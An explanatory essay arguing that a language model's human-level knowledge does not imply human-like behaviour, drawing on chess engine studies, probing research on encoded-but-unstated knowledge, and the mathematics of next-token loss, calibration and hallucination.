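# Does human-level knowledge make language models behave like humans?

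## The inference from knowledge to behaviour

A large language model is a computer program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. Companies train these models on an enormous quantity of human writing, and the trained models hold much of what people know, from the rules of chess to how someone feels when a friend lets them down. Having this knowledge does not guarantee that a model will act as people act, though some models may. Inferring the behaviour from the knowledge requires a general premise about knowledge that has clear counterexamples.

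### How a language model produces text

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters, including punctuation (Shanahan, 2022, *Talking About Large Language Models*). Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, strictly defines a language model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns a probability distribution over the next token. The function does nothing until someone builds it into a larger system, such as a chatbot app.

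A program generates text by running the model in a loop. Suppose the input is "The first person to walk on the Moon was", one of Shanahan's examples. The model assigns a high probability to "Neil" and small probabilities to many other tokens, such as "an", which could begin "an American". The program then samples, meaning it picks one token at random, favouring those with higher probability. If it picks "Neil", it adds "Neil" to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, where "Armstrong" is now close to certain. Because sampling is random, the same question can get different answers, so a single striking transcript is weak evidence of how a model behaves, and a fair description has to cover the spread of its answers.

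*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), written at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, describes the two stages in which developers make these models. In the first, pretraining, the model receives the beginnings of documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads, and predicts what comes next. A formula called the loss function scores each prediction, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the text that actually follows. The result is called a base model. The model also gains most of its knowledge in pretraining, because predicting text well requires it. For example, if a document contains "What is 347 × 28?" and the start of a worked solution, continuing it correctly requires a working method for long multiplication.

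Post-training covers everything after that. Developers feed in dialogues between a user and an assistant, and adjust the model's parameters to make helpful and accurate replies more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely. Marks and his co-authors call the character who gives these replies the Assistant, and distinguish it from the model that produces its words. A base model can serve as a crude chatbot even without this stage. Shanahan describes a program that puts a hidden passage in front of the user's question. The passage introduces a conversation with a knowledgeable AI agent and includes a couple of sample questions and answers, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the user's question.

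### The argument in premises

Written out, the inference looks like this:

1. The model encodes human-level knowledge.
2. Whatever encodes human-level knowledge behaves in a human-like way.
3. Therefore the model behaves in a human-like way.

If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The dispute is mostly about premise 2. Shanahan denies that a bare model "really" knows anything, but he finds it acceptable to say that the model encodes knowledge as an encyclopedia does, and he thinks one can reasonably claim that it encodes everyday knowledge no encyclopedia captures. Premise 1 requires only that the model encode knowledge in this sense and that the knowledge be as good as people's in the subject at hand.

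The encyclopedia is a weak counterexample to premise 2. It holds a great deal of human knowledge and does not behave at all, but a defender can fairly reply that the premise was only meant to cover systems that use their knowledge. A stronger counterexample would be a system or person that knows a subject thoroughly, acts on that knowledge, and still does not act like the people in question.

Rejecting premise 2 is no reason to reject premise 1, since a model that behaves oddly may still know its subject well. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) treats "LLMs think like humans" and "LLMs do not understand anything" as opposite errors. People who make the first infer a human-like mind from good performance, and people who make the second take next-token training as proof that the model understands nothing. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) borrows the term "anthropocentric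 bias" for the related habit of dismissing an ability because the system does not achieve it in a recognisably human way.

The answer determines how far people can use their intuitions about other people to predict what a model will do, and they do rely on those intuitions. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, showed survey respondents how a model had answered one question and asked whether this changed how likely they thought it was to answer another correctly. They collected 18,972 such judgements across 79 tasks. To show what can go wrong, they imagine a model that can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. A mathematics student like that would be very strange, so a user who sees the model solve the harder problems also gives it the easier ones, and gets wrong answers. When the stakes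 were high, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than weaker ones on the questions people chose for them, because a short exchange had left people overconfident. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) reports the same habit in a laboratory experiment. Participants predicted GPT-4o's choices in a series of decision problems, and their average predictions were closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. Both models are now old, and newer ones may have fewer odd gaps in ability, but releasing a new model does not stop users from expecting it to behave like a person.

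### Playing well and playing like a person

The inference fails to distinguish between knowledge, behaviour and process. Knowledge here means information in a model's internal states that someone can read out or show to affect the outputs, even if it never appears in those outputs. Behaviour is the mapping from inputs to outputs, and process is the internal computation that produces it. A schoolchild and a pocket calculator can both answer 9,716 to the multiplication above, which is the same behaviour produced by different processes. Those processes can lead to different errors, since a child may drop a carry in the final addition and write 9,616, but a working calculator will not make that mistake.

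We can usually infer people's behaviour from their knowledge because the process that turns one into the other hardly varies between people. Anyone who knows long multiplication also has a human memory, which tires and loses carried digits. If a system uses a different process, its knowledge of the method predicts its correct answers but little else about its behaviour.

The terms "human-level" and "human-like" need separate meanings. A human-level system is as good as people at a task, however it reaches the result. A human-like system resembles people in the pattern of its outputs, including hesitations, errors and limits. Chess engines show how much the two can differ. They have outplayed the best humans since about 2005, and researchers can compare their moves with the enormous number of human games recorded on websites.

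*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young et al., 2020) tested whether strong chess engines play the moves that people play. The study took positions from human games on the site Lichess, sorted them into nine bands by the players' ratings (about half a million positions in each), and counted how often an engine picked the move that the human had made. Stockfish, then the reigning computer chess champion, matched the human move 33 to 41% of the time. Leela, which learned by playing against itself, matched it at most 46% of the time.

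Websites weaken Stockfish by limiting how many moves ahead it can search, which brings its results down to the level of ordinary players but does not make its moves more like theirs. Every weakened version still matched strong players better than weak ones, and the strongest version available was generally the best at predicting even a fairly poor player's moves. Human players also think for a long time over some positions and resign in others, and *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) identified no existing engine that modelled either behaviour.

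Language models show a similar gap between how well they perform and how closely they resemble humans. In *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025), OpenAI's o3 did so well on sentences that confuse human readers that its performance no longer resembled theirs. GPT-5.6 Sol, a later OpenAI model, solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch word puzzles in *The Shared Word* (2026) that all three human judgments had got wrong. Models can also fail where most people succeed. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) lists puzzle words, such as "data" and "papa", that more than 80% of people found and models missed more than 92% of the time. An average score would not show these differences. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (2026) argues for measuring human-likeness separately from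 how much people like a model's answers.

### Knowing how three-year-olds talk

A defender of premise 2 has a good reply to the chess engine example, which is that Stockfish has knowledge of chess but not of chess players. A language model also has knowledge of people, because it was trained on what they say about themselves, and perhaps this kind of knowledge produces human-like behaviour.

Linguists know a lot about how small children form the past tense. Hein, Driemel and colleagues (2024), in *Errors of multiple exponence in child English*, searched recordings of English-speaking children for the past tense of 37 common irregular verbs and found 103,590 forms. Errors like "eated" were the most common type (1,771 cases), while "ated" was much rarer (382). "Eated" errors peaked at roughly 2% of forms between 30 and 40 months of age. When the three- and four-year-olds in *Children's Acquisition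 of the English Past‐Tense* produced a past tense for an invented verb like "bize", they chose the regular "bized" over an irregular form such as "boze" 88% of the time. A linguist who knows all this knows more about the speech of three-year-olds than any three-year-old does, but still says "ate" rather than "eated".

The linguist could do an impression of a three-year-old, and the research would improve it. An amateur would probably put "eated" in every other sentence, whereas the linguist knows that children nearly always get the form right. So knowledge of people makes human-like behaviour possible. But whether the behaviour appears depends on what the speaker is trying to do or, for a model, on what its training and instructions lead it to produce, a factor that Premise 2 leaves out.

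Exam questions provide a rough parallel for language models. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 20 models, including GPT-5, on questions whose difficulty for real students had been measured. Each of the 667 medical licensing questions had been tested on over 300 medical students. Questions that students found hard were often trivial for the models, and largely remained so when the researchers told a model to answer as a weak student. Even when the models were given the correct answer, their estimates of difficulty had an average rank correlation of only 0.28 with the actual difficulty for students, where 1 would be the same ordering and 0 no relation. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1 at 0.44. Unlike the linguist, who has an accurate picture of the children, these models had learned the medicine without learning much about what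 medical students find hard. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

### A different claim, about training

Premise 2 is easy to confuse with the claim that training on human text produces human-like behaviour. That claim rests on the training objective, not on how much the model knows. If training rewards a model for predicting what people write, the model should come to write as people do, mistakes included. A small model trained only on transcripts of toddlers, for example, would know very little but might still produce "eated" about as often as toddlers do.

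Research on chess gives some support to the claim about training. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg also built an engine, Maia, by training Leela's neural network design on human games to predict a person's next move. Maia matched human moves up to 53% of the time, and each version was best at predicting players near the rating it was trained on. Letting it search ahead, which makes engines strong, made it worse at predicting human moves. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* reports that GPT-3.5, a language model not known to have been trained specifically for chess, also produced human-like moves. This evidence suggests that language models have more in common with Maia than with Stockfish.

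Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short companion to the paper by Marks and his co-authors, says that human-like behaviour "appears to be the default". The longer paper is more guarded. Marks and colleagues cite assistants that express frustration over a hard task although no one set out to train this, but they also discuss mistakes that few people would make, such as stating that 9.11 is larger than 9.9. They attribute these mistakes to the underlying model being too limited to portray a human-like character accurately. That may be right, but it makes the claim harder to test, because an inhuman mistake is then only weak evidence against it.

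Knowing a model's training objective is also not enough to tell whether it behaves like people. *Language models are different from humans, and that's okay* points out that a system can learn one capacity because it helps with another goal, so what training rewarded does not reveal everything the system learned to do. Finding out requires giving the model and people the same inputs and comparing their responses, including their errors. A high exam score can't replace this test because it bears only on premise 1.

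## Knowledge a model holds and knowledge it shows

An exam score is imperfect evidence even for premise 1, the claim that a model encodes human-level knowledge. A correct answer may be a lucky guess, and a model may answer wrongly even when it has the information. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that can say where Oasis played its first gig (the Boardwalk club) but fails when asked who played their first gig at the Boardwalk. Someone who saw only the second answer would wrongly conclude that the model had never learned the fact.

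### Competence and performance

Linguists usually describe this gap using Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, a person's underlying ability, and performance, what the person does with it on a particular occasion. For example, "The key the guest lost was brass" is easy to understand. "The key the guest the porter greeted lost was brass" inserts another clause by the same grammatical rule, but most readers can't understand it. The usual explanation is that readers know the rule but run out of working memory.

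*Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) doubts that language models have a split of this kind, because nothing in their design suggests that more time or memory would change how they handle such sentences. But models do fall short of their abilities for other reasons. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) discusses their trouble counting the r's in "strawberry", a word they receive as a few tokens instead of ten letters. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes a base model that cannot reply in the format required by a false-belief test, which asks what someone mistakenly thinks. The model may still show the ability by giving the right completion a higher probability. People rarely face these obstacles, so a model with exactly a person's competence could still make very different mistakes.

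Researchers who want to measure competence therefore examine more than the model's answers. *XCOMPS* (2025) treats a model's replies to questions about language as a measure of performance and its internal states as a direct measure of competence, with the probabilities it assigns to sentences in between. This ranking is valid only if what researchers find in the internal states is the model's own knowledge, so they need a way to check that.

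### What a probe can show

As a model processes text, each layer produces long lists of numbers, called its internal states. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to predict something from those numbers. For example, they might record the states for a thousand true and false statements, train the probe to tell the true ones from the false ones, and test it on new statements. If it succeeds, they say the model encodes whether a statement is true.

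The search for knowledge that models hold but don't state grew out of *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022). The researchers worried that a model trained to imitate people may copy their errors, and that a model trained to please human raters may produce errors the raters can't detect. (Training to predict text rewards a model for writing what it encodes as false whenever the speaker in the text would get it wrong.) Without using labelled examples, their method looked for a direction in a model's internal states along which a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. Across six models and ten question-answering datasets, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the models directly, and it stayed accurate when the prompt led the models to generate wrong answers.

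A successful probe may have learned the task by itself. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model encodes parts of speech. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) points out that a probe could simply memorise that "walk" goes with "verb", without using anything the model has worked out about the word's role in the sentence. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. They then calculated:

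selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the random task

A probe that does well on both the real labels and the random ones is good at memorising, so its success is weak evidence about the model. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves us unable to tell whether the model has the information. The control can also mislead. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one method scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. This made it look like the least selective method in the study, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The control depends on the assumption that a model's internal states contain nothing that would help with random labels, which the paper questions.

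Another problem is that a probe may predict wrong answers from the question alone. Questions about obscure people are hard for nearly every model, so a probe could predict errors just by detecting obscurity. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) distinguishes public information, which any model could extract from the question, from private information, such as whether this particular model retrieved the answer. Only private information would support the claim that a model knows when it is wrong.

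### Changing the state and changing the prompt

A model's internal states can also contain information that doesn't affect what it writes. Researchers test for this by changing the states and checking whether the output changes to match. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) did this with eight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters, looking at the first token of each answer to short factual questions. When a model preferred a wrong token, a trained probe could still pick out the right one from other answers of the same kind in 27 to 31% of cases, compared with 10 to 15% for a probe trained on random labels. They then edited the final internal state to give the right token as much support as right answers normally get. After this edit, the models chose the right token in 83 to 92% of the failures, while random edits of the same size worked in less than 1%.

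This is weaker evidence of encoding than it sounds, because the researchers supplied the right answer. A strong enough push towards a token will make almost any model produce it, whether or not the model had stored the fact. The edit also worked no better on failures where a probe had found the answer than on other failures. Even after the first token was corrected, only 31 to 38% of the full answers were correct.

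Ruscio and Thompson's other experiment is more convincing. They found questions that a model answered correctly in one prompt format but not in another, copied an internal state from the successful run into the failing one, and let the model finish. This recovered the first token of the right answer in 56 to 89% of cases, compared with 0 to 12% when the copied state came from a different question. Here the missing information came from the model itself. But the experiment used only 18 to 45 pairs of prompts per model, and it can't detect knowledge of a fact that the model never gets right.

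Outsiders can't use either method on a commercial model whose internal states are secret, but they can look for a prompt that elicits the fact. Calderon and colleagues took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and gave each model the original passage, cut off just before the answer. They counted a fact as encoded if the model supplied the answer more than half the time, either by completing the sentence or by answering a question placed at the end of the passage. One successful prompt is enough to show that the model has stored the fact, because a model can't reliably reproduce an unguessable fact that it hasn't stored.

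The weakness here is that the passage might help the model work out the answer. Calderon and colleagues tried to prevent this by removing guessable facts and switching off step-by-step reasoning. A failure proves much less than a success, because a prompt that nobody tried might have worked.

### Answers that models encode and do not give

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) gave hidden knowledge a measurable definition. They paired correct answers to a question with incorrect ones, and defined a model's knowledge of the question as the fraction of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. The score can come from the model's output probabilities or from a probe on its internal states. The model has hidden knowledge if the probe ranks the answers better than every output-based score the researchers tried.

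One question asks which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. Gemma 2 9B, a Google model, gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. The output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in only three of them, while the probe did so in all eight.

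The full study used about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and spouses, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question from each of three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. On average, the probe measured 40% more knowledge than the best output-based score, though the gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the model never produced the true answer in 1,000 attempts, but when the researchers added it to the list by hand, the probe ranked it above every wrong answer.

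Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) had earlier found, in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, that a model's internal states best predict whether its answer is correct at the words of the answer itself. If a model writes "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the states at "Hartford" are better predictors than those at the end of the sentence. When they sampled 30 answers per question and used a probe to choose one, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points for some kinds of question, including ones where the model was usually wrong but occasionally right. However, a probe trained on one task rarely did better on a different kind of task than the model's output scores alone. This is evidence against a single truth signal that is present in the model but not used in its answers.

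Some of this knowledge may be less hidden than it looks. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES to all 1,200. A probe of its internal states gave valid conclusions a higher score than invalid ones 96% of the time. The model also computes scores for YES and NO before it answers. The YES score was always far higher, but it exceeded the NO score by more for the valid conclusion 89% of the time. Requiring a larger gap before counting an answer as YES raised accuracy from 50% to 81% without using internal states, and putting four worked examples in the prompt did about as well. In a model of 8 billion parameters, the probe added almost nothing to the output scores.

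That objection only partly applies to *Inside-Out*. A badly placed cut-off cannot explain a difference in ranking, because adding the same amount to every answer's score doesn't change their order. But Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote out their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as a probe did. Gekhman and colleagues compared short answers to the same question, which leaves fewer such cues but does not rule them out entirely. Villuri and colleagues tested only artificial tasks in English, so neither study establishes how much of a model's knowledge is hidden in general.

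Whichever estimate is closer, the models in both studies gave wrong answers while carrying information that favoured the right ones, and small changes can lead them to give the right ones. In another paper called *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) gave 16 models the first token of the correct answer. This corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on questions whose answers were longer than one token. Although the token reveals part of the answer, the models also continued a correct beginning more confidently than an incorrect one that had been equally likely beforehand, which suggests they recognised it. People stuck for a word are often helped by its first sound, so this general kind of forgetting occurs in humans too.

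Other ways of getting an answer out of a model have no obvious human equivalent. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) replaced the written reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with having reasoning switched off, this raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of factual questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated sentence contained no information, but it gave the model more computation before it answered. Real reasoning helped more, mainly because the model wrote down related facts that led it to the right one. The gain from the repeated sentence also counts against the view that extra time makes no difference to what a model can do, at least for factual recall.

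A language model's expressions of doubt can also fail to reflect what it knows. *Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) studied a small model of classical Chinese using 92 descriptions of historical events. Perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to the model, was 2.39 times as high for invented events as for real ones, so the model did distinguish them. Yet it used more expressions of doubt on questions it knew than on those it didn't. Classical authors used such expressions as a matter of style, which the model had learned. A reader who took them as signs of uncertainty, as they might with a person, would trust the model more on questions it didn't know.

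### Being good at language and being good at thought

Competence may have parts that develop unevenly. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova et al., 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence, knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language, from functional linguistic competence, the ability to understand and use language in the world. Someone with only formal competence could write a grammatically flawless paragraph about a chess game in which the pieces make illegal moves. The distinction comes from neuroscience. *Large Language Models* (2023) gives the example of people with aphasia, who can lose much of their grammar and still solve logic puzzles or work out what someone else is thinking.

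Mahowald and colleagues judged that the models of the time had surprisingly good formal competence but were unreliable at functional tasks, which often required special fine-tuning or outside tools. The strong version of this view is that predicting the next word gives a model only formal competence.

The description of models' abilities clearly no longer fits later models. Companies now train models to write out long solutions before answering, and Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues note that this has greatly improved their mathematics and programming. This improvement does not refute the strong version, because those models have had a good deal of training beyond next-token prediction, much as Mahowald and colleagues said they would need.

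Base models are a better test, since they have had no such training. Villuri and colleagues included a base model of 4 billion parameters in their logic experiment, and it judged 91.4% of the conclusions correctly. Formal reasoning is part of functional competence, so next-token prediction can evidently produce some of that competence. The figure probably overstates the model's ability, because some of the false conclusions sounded implausible even without the premises, but "only" is still too strong. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) supports the same conclusion for factual knowledge. Reinforcement learning made models reliable on facts that they had previously produced only rarely, and it did so by rewarding their own occasional correct answers, without adding new facts.

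The evidence from the brain isn't enough to defend the strong version of the claim. *The Quo Vadis of the Relationship between Language and Large Language Models* (2023) objects that separate brain circuits in adults don't show that language and thought develop separately. If children learn partly through language how to think, a system trained on language might too. The original claim remains useful only as a warning that fluent writing is poor evidence of sound reasoning.

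### How far "human-level" applies

The best models have far broader factual knowledge than any individual. Calderon and colleagues tested 13 models and found that GPT-5 and Gemini 3 encoded 95 to 98% of the Wikipedia facts in the study. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the facts even from the least-visited fifth of pages. The study included no human participants, but nobody could supply the missing words in nearly all of two thousand passages from across an encyclopedia. Models can also beat people on problems where recall isn't enough, as GPT-5.6 Sol did on the Dutch word puzzles, so premise 1 is true for subjects like these.

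"Human-level" overstates the result when it suggests that a model has everything a knowledgeable person has. The models that easily answered medical exam questions were poor at judging which ones medical students would find hard, and we expect a teacher to do more than answer questions. Comparisons with people can also put the model at a disadvantage. *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that human participants often get instructions and practice trials, whereas researchers may give a model the question with no preparation.

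The larger problem is that models don't always state the facts they have encoded. Calderon and colleagues asked four questions about each fact, two in the order of the original text and two in reverse, and required the model to get each one right more than half the time. The leading models that encoded nearly everything failed this test on 26 to 34% of the facts without reasoning and on 11 to 12% with it. They had the most trouble with rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro could directly recall 84.6% of the facts it had encoded from popular pages, but 63.3% of those from obscure ones. When the models could choose from a list, reversed questions were no harder than those in the original order, so the models had evidently stored the connection but couldn't always use it.

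Models released since then may recall more, and facts from Wikipedia are only one kind of knowledge. But these failures occurred within single models, whose parameters did not change between questions. The same encoded knowledge can therefore lead to different answers within one model, even before we compare that model with a person. To predict Gemini 3 Pro's answer to a question, someone who knew everything it encodes would still need to know how the question was worded and whether reasoning was switched on.

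## What next-token prediction rewards

The best argument for human-like output is based on the training objective rather than encoded knowledge. A model that predicted people's text perfectly would write as those people do. The proof is short, but real models fail to meet its conditions in several ways. Even a perfect model could produce text unlike anyone's if the sampling program changed its token probabilities.

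### The loss and its minimum

The model assigns a probability to each token in the training text, given the tokens before it. The token's surprisal is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 when the probability is 1 and rises as the probability falls. The loss is the average surprisal over the text, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

Suppose people on a forum are answering a question about the capital of Australia, and 60% of them write "Canberra" while 40% write "Sydney". Suppose also that nothing earlier on the page helps to predict which answer comes next. The loss on these answers depends on how the model divides its probability between the two cities:

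| Probability given to "Canberra" | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.984 |
| 100% | infinite |

A model that assigns all its probability to the right answer gets the worst possible score, because it gives none to "Sydney", which people do write. To get the best score, a model must give "Sydney" a probability equal to how often people write it.

The same is true of any text. Let p be the probability of a token in human text, given the text before it, and let q be the probability that the model gives it. Since −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), averaging over the text gives:

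average surprisal = entropy of the text + divergence of the model from the text

The entropy is the average of −log p. It measures how unpredictable the text is and doesn't depend on the model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence is the average of log(p/q). It is never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. The loss is the entropy plus the divergence, so it is lowest when the two distributions match. *Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) uses this identity in a proof, and *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* also treats minimising the loss as minimising the average divergence. In the forum example, the entropy is 0.673 nats, and the model that gives "Canberra" 90% has a divergence of 0.311 nats.

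Developers can measure only the sum of the two terms. Nobody knows the exact entropy of human writing, so developers can't tell from the loss alone how close a model is to a perfect match.

### From single tokens to whole texts

A system that learns to predict one token at a time might seem able to match people's word choices without matching their paragraphs. For a perfect predictor, the chain rule of probability excludes this. The probability of a text is the probability of its first token, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on to the end:

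p(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × … × p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

If half of all letters begin with "Dear" and a fifth of those continue with "Sir", then a tenth of all letters begin "Dear Sir". A program that samples from a perfect predictor picks "Dear" half the time and then "Sir" a fifth of the time, so a tenth of its letters also begin "Dear Sir". If it picks every later token the same way, it writes each possible letter as often as people do. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that people also produce one word at a time, and that in purely statistical terms this matters no more for a model than for a human speaker.

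The target of next-token prediction is the whole distribution of text that the training documents were sampled from. A program that copied random training documents would reproduce the sample but give no probability to the many other things people write.

This is the strongest case for human-like output, and it depends on how well the model predicts text rather than on how much it knows. A perfect predictor of the forum would answer "Sydney" 40% of the time, so a model that is sure of "Canberra" matches people less closely, even though it is correct. Knowledge makes the output more human-like only where it helps predict what people will write.

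### The error that training leaves

Real models do not reach the minimum loss. Doing so may require more than human ability, since some text is harder to predict than to write. Suppose a model's loss is 0.01 nats per token above the entropy. It then gives the true next token about 1% less probability than it should, on a geometric average. Over 1,000 tokens, a page or two of English, the excess adds up to 10 nats. A judge who knew the human and model distributions could compare the probability of a human text under each. The expected logarithm of the ratio would be 10 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 22,000 to 1 that a person wrote it.

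No reader knows both distributions, and whether a reader would notice an error depends on which tokens have the wrong probabilities. Suppose people choose equally often between "big" and "large", and a model picks "big" 57% of the time. Its divergence at that choice is about 0.01 nats, and nobody would notice the difference in a page of text. Now suppose a model puts 1% of its probability at every step on tokens that no person would write there. Its divergence is also about 0.01 nats per token, but a 1,000-token text would contain about ten of these strange tokens.

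In *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction*, Cao and Vempala (2025) prove a theorem about recurrent neural networks, which read a text in order and carry a summary of it forward. When a network that optimises next-token prediction continues the opening of a document it has not seen, no algorithm of limited length that examines the next k tokens can tell its continuation from the real one. A larger k requires a larger network, but the required size does not depend on the document's length. Text that an all-knowing judge could identify as machine-written may therefore pass every practical test. The theorem assumes successful training, so it does not establish that any particular commercial model writes text this good.

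A model's design can also prevent it from reaching the minimum. Kalai and colleagues give the example of trigram models, common in the 1980s and 1990s, which predicted each word from the previous two. After "She lost it and was completely out of", such a model's prediction depends only on "out of", so it has no basis for choosing between "her mind" and "his mind". If the same sentence with "He" is equally common, the model must get at least half of these sentences wrong. Modern models use far more of the preceding text and complete both versions correctly.

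Training can also leave serious errors because it differs from generation, as Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*. During training, the model sees the correct beginning of an answer before it predicts each later token. In a planning problem, that beginning may give away the rest of the solution, so the model can learn to predict the later steps without learning how to choose the first. When it then has to generate the whole answer itself, it gets the first step wrong, and therefore the later ones too. They report such failures in two network designs, Transformer and Mamba, on problems of the same kind as those in training.

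### What the writer knew

People draw on knowledge that isn't in the text they are writing. Someone who types "My sister was born on" knows the date, but a model has only the sentence. If nothing in the text favours any date and all 365 are equally likely, the best possible prediction gives each a probability of 1 in 365. A program that picks dates with these probabilities will, over thousands of such sentences, spread them across the year as real birthdays are spread. But each date will be wrong 364 times in 365, and almost no one gets a sister's birthday wrong that often.

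*Formalizing the Sufficiency Gap* (Corielli, 2026) gives a condition for when text is enough to predict the next token. The next token depends on the preceding text and on circumstances outside it, such as facts, goals and beliefs. A text-only predictor averages over those circumstances. The average is a good guide if knowing the circumstances as well as the text would barely improve the prediction. It is a poor guide to a birthday that the text doesn't reveal, because knowing the date would determine the answer.

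Corielli's main example is a sequence of 0s and 1s that comes either from strict alternation or from a fair coin. Suppose the sequence has alternated so far, and an ideal predictor gives strict alternation an 80% chance. It then gives the next alternating digit a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5, or 90%. If a coin is producing the digits, the true probability is 50%, so the predictor is much too confident, even though it has made the best use of the digits so far. Further training would not correct this, because 90% is the right figure across all the sequences that look like this one.

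Outside evidence, such as a retrieved document, can help. If a source reports that the digits come from a coin, the predictor will come to favour the coin only if the source is right more than 80% of the time. A model must also have learned to treat such reports as evidence. More text can also help, because a long document often reveals the context it came from. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) treats this context as a hidden variable that changes which words are likely. Three pages of a letter may make it obvious that the writer is a doctor but give no hint of her sister's birthday.

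Kalai and colleagues use birthdays to explain why language models hallucinate, or confidently produce plausible falsehoods. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn. A model that always answered "I don't know" would avoid such errors, but it would predict text very badly. People who write that someone was born on a certain date have usually looked it up, and people who don't know the date seldom begin the sentence. The training text therefore contains many confident dates and few admissions of ignorance in such sentences, and a model that matches it will write a confident date whether or not it has the information.

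Kalai and colleagues' mathematical argument uses the language model as a classifier, which labels a statement valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability and invalid otherwise. Apart from small corrections, the rate at which the model generates errors is at least twice the classifier's error rate on an even mix of valid statements and random errors. No classifier can tell true from false birthdays for people it has never read about, because birthdays follow no pattern. To estimate how common such people are, they use a method that goes back to Alan Turing, in which the share of facts that appear exactly once in a sample indicates how much remains unseen. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, a base model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts.

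The bound assumes that the model is calibrated, meaning that the statements it assigns high probability make up about the same share of its output as of the training text. Minimizing the loss tends to produce this calibration, because if scaling all the high probabilities up or down together would lower the loss, training has not reached a minimum. A model that never hallucinated would therefore have to be badly calibrated. A system that never hallucinates is easy to build. For example, it could look up a fixed set of questions in a database, do arithmetic with a calculator and answer "I don't know" to everything else. Its output would be more reliable than a base model's but much less like the training text.

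The theorem covers a slightly different case from the sister's birthday, because it concerns facts that the distribution of text does contain. A model that matched this distribution perfectly would make no errors, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, but learning to do so would take a prohibitive amount of data. No amount of data will supply the sister's birthday if nobody ever writes it down. *Innovation* (2026) notes that an earlier version of the framework, published by Kalai and Vempala in 2024, has no notion of truth apart from the text. Under that version, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it produces a statement that Wikipedia lacks, even a true one.

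Experiments support the claim that the loss produces calibrated models. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) sampled many answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". They took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. A calibrated model should be right on 70% of the questions where this share is 70%. Base models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters came close to this when they answered in a word or a sentence. The explanation is again that training removes easy improvements. A model that was 70% confident but only 60% accurate could lower its loss by reducing its confidence. To do so, it must be able to estimate, before it begins, which answer it will give. Calibration became unreliable when the models wrote out their reasoning before answering, as this theory predicted.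 Parts of the theory still lack a full proof.

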